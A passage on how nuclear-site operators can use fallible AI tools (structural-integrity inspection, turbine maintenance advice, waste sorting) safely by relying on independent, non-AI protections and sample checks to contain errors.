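Operators can assume that the AI will fail and still use it in these ways if something else can contain the failure. With strong enough containment, the site gets the lower doses but has to pay for the steel. Where no independent protection exists, assuming failure does conflict with reducing doses. For example, a structural-integrity tool that acts as a supervisor reduces inspectors' exposure only by letting them skip inspections that would have caught its mistakes. Operators can get some of the benefit at a tolerable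 risk by using the tool on components whose failure would be harmless and inspecting a random sample of the components it clears.

It can be hard to tell which uses are harmless. The three regulators describe an AI that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine, which is not a nuclear safety system. If the reduced maintenance causes more unplanned turbine shutdowns, the reactor also shuts down more often, and its protection systems have to act more often than they should.

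The waste-sorting proposal needs the same scrutiny. Manual sorting puts no items in the wrong waste category, while the AI currently detects about 80% of the items it should pick out. The AI's main promised benefit is speed. A separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, would check the radioactivity of the items the AI identifies. This would protect against wrong identifications, but the site also needs a check on the items the AI misses.
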